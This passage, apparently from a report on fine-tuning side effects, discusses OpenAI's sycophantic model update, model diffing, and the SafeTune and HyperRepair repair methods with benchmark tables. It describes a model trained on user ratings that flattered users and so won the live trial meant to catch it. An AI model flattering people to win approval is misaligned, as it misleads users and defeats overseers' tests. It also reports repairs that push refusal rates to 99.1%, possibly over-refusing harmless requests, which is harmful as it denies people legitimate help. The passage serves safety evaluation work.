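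OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately couldn't have revealed a problem caused by the combination. The live trial was also poorly suited to catching this failure, because it relied heavily on users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win.

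Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the live trial's results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users volunteer for earlier trials, and announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

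It isn't known whether model diffing would have caught the problem, because nobody seems to have published an internal comparison of the two versions. One encouraging result is that Anthropic amplified the difference between two Claude models and noticed a bluntness that it traced to training against flattery. Sycophancy also shows up in everyday conversations, so a language model comparing both versions' answers to ordinary prompts would have had a fair chance of finding it.

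But a better detector might not have changed the decision. OpenAI already had a warning from testers who knew the model well, but gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A shift in some internal feature would have been harder to interpret than a tester's complaint, and just as easy to overrule. It would probably have helped more to agree in advance that an unexplained warning delays the launch until someone has tested it.

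### Repairing lost safety with SafeTune

Once a test finds a loss, the developer should use new prompts, probes or brief retraining to check whether the ability is suppressed or erased. The result helps in choosing a repair. If only calibration has suffered, for instance, temperature scaling may be enough.

For weakened refusals, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, which brings dozens of published repairs into one software library. They fall into four groups:

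| Repair | What the developer needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the weights | The tuned model and earlier reference models | Seconds |
| Repeat the tuning with a safety constraint | The original assistant and the tuning data | Hours |
| Train the tuned model against harmful content | Examples to unlearn and examples to retain | Up to hours |
| Steer the activations during use | Control over how the model runs, and prompts for calibration | A calibration run, but no repaired checkpoint |

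The team first measured how much damage ordinary tuning does. They trained four assistants of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven safety tests. Of the 16 tuned models, 15 refused less than before. The size of the drop was hard to predict from the kind of data. Training on code lowered Qwen3 4B's refusal rate by only 0.3 points but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Results also varied between tests. One medical model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, so a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed most of the problem.

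Several repairs raised refusal rates sharply. One unlearning method raised the rate for the Llama model trained on code from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above the original assistant's 78.1%. A model with a rate that high may also be refusing harmless requests. SafeTune can measure those refusals separately, but the comparison of repairs doesn't report them. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

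### Repairing general abilities with HyperRepair

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, try to restore general abilities without changing the tuned model's weights. They attach a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that reads its intermediate activations and corrects the final ones:

$$h_{repaired} = h_{tuned} + \lambda(x)\,h_{side}$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the prompt $x$. It should be close to 1 on general prompts and close to 0 on prompts from the new speciality, so the tuned model answers those as before.

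A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the weights of the side network. It takes as input a "fingerprint" of the tuned model, which records how far the average activations at each layer have moved from the base model's on 150 general prompts. To train the hypernetwork, the team tuned nine models from the same base on different tasks and trained a side network for each. The trained hypernetwork can produce a repair for a model tuned on a new task in under a minute on one A100 GPU, with no examples from that task. The preparation takes much longer, so the method suits a company that tunes many models from the same base.

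On six models tuned on tasks that the hypernetwork hadn't seen, the repair raised the average score on 15 general tests from about 82.5% of the base models' score to 93.4%. The models kept 99.5% of their performance on the new task. But recovery was very uneven, as the results for a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned to classify contract clauses show:

| Test | Base model | After tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
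| WinoGrande (common sense) | 74.4 | 71.0 | 76.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 54.7 | 40.1 | 49.5 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 |

On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25, the repair achieved almost nothing. The average partly hides such failures because it includes scores above the base model's, such as the one on WinoGrande.

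The side networks and the hypernetwork also trained on examples for the same 15 tests, mostly from the tests' training sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from new training for these tests rather than recovery of what the model had lost. The results don't show whether the repair would restore an ability the tests don't cover, such as this model's Portuguese, and the team ran no safety tests.

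### Why a repaired model needs every test again

A repair is another change to the model, and it can damage abilities that had survived the tuning. In the SafeTune experiments, a method called SCRUB reduced the score on grade-school mathematics to zero. In a medical case study, a full-strength weight patch cut refusals to 13.5% and the score on a medical exam to 20.7%, although the tuned model had refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests and scored 50.6% on the exam. A gentler patch worked much better, raising HarmBench refusals to 72.0% and the exam score to 53.1% in about four seconds. Even so, the model still refused less than the original assistant, which had managed 87.0%. (The repair in *Spectral Unforgetting*, which was meant to restore general abilities, pushed one model's refusals below their original level.)

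A repair can also improve the headline safety score and leave the relevant problem in place. Seth and colleagues tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions and then tested it on general harmful requests and on attempts to get unfair lending decisions:

| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Replies citing traits such as sex or religion |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 91.5% | 66.7% |
| After tuning | 87.5% | 95.8% |
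| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 83.3% |

The repaired model was safer than the original on the general test but still worse on the lending test, which matters most to a lender. A developer who repeated only the general test would have had no reason to look further. The lending percentages are rough, because they appear to come from a test of only 24 prompts.

The second round of tests needs new prompts, because a model that is repeatedly adjusted and retested on the same ones may eventually pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly beyond the tolerance. When a single pass was enough for release, at least one candidate passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. It is simpler to try repairs on one set of prompts, choose a single version, and test it once on another set. If that version fails,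 the earlier model stays in service.
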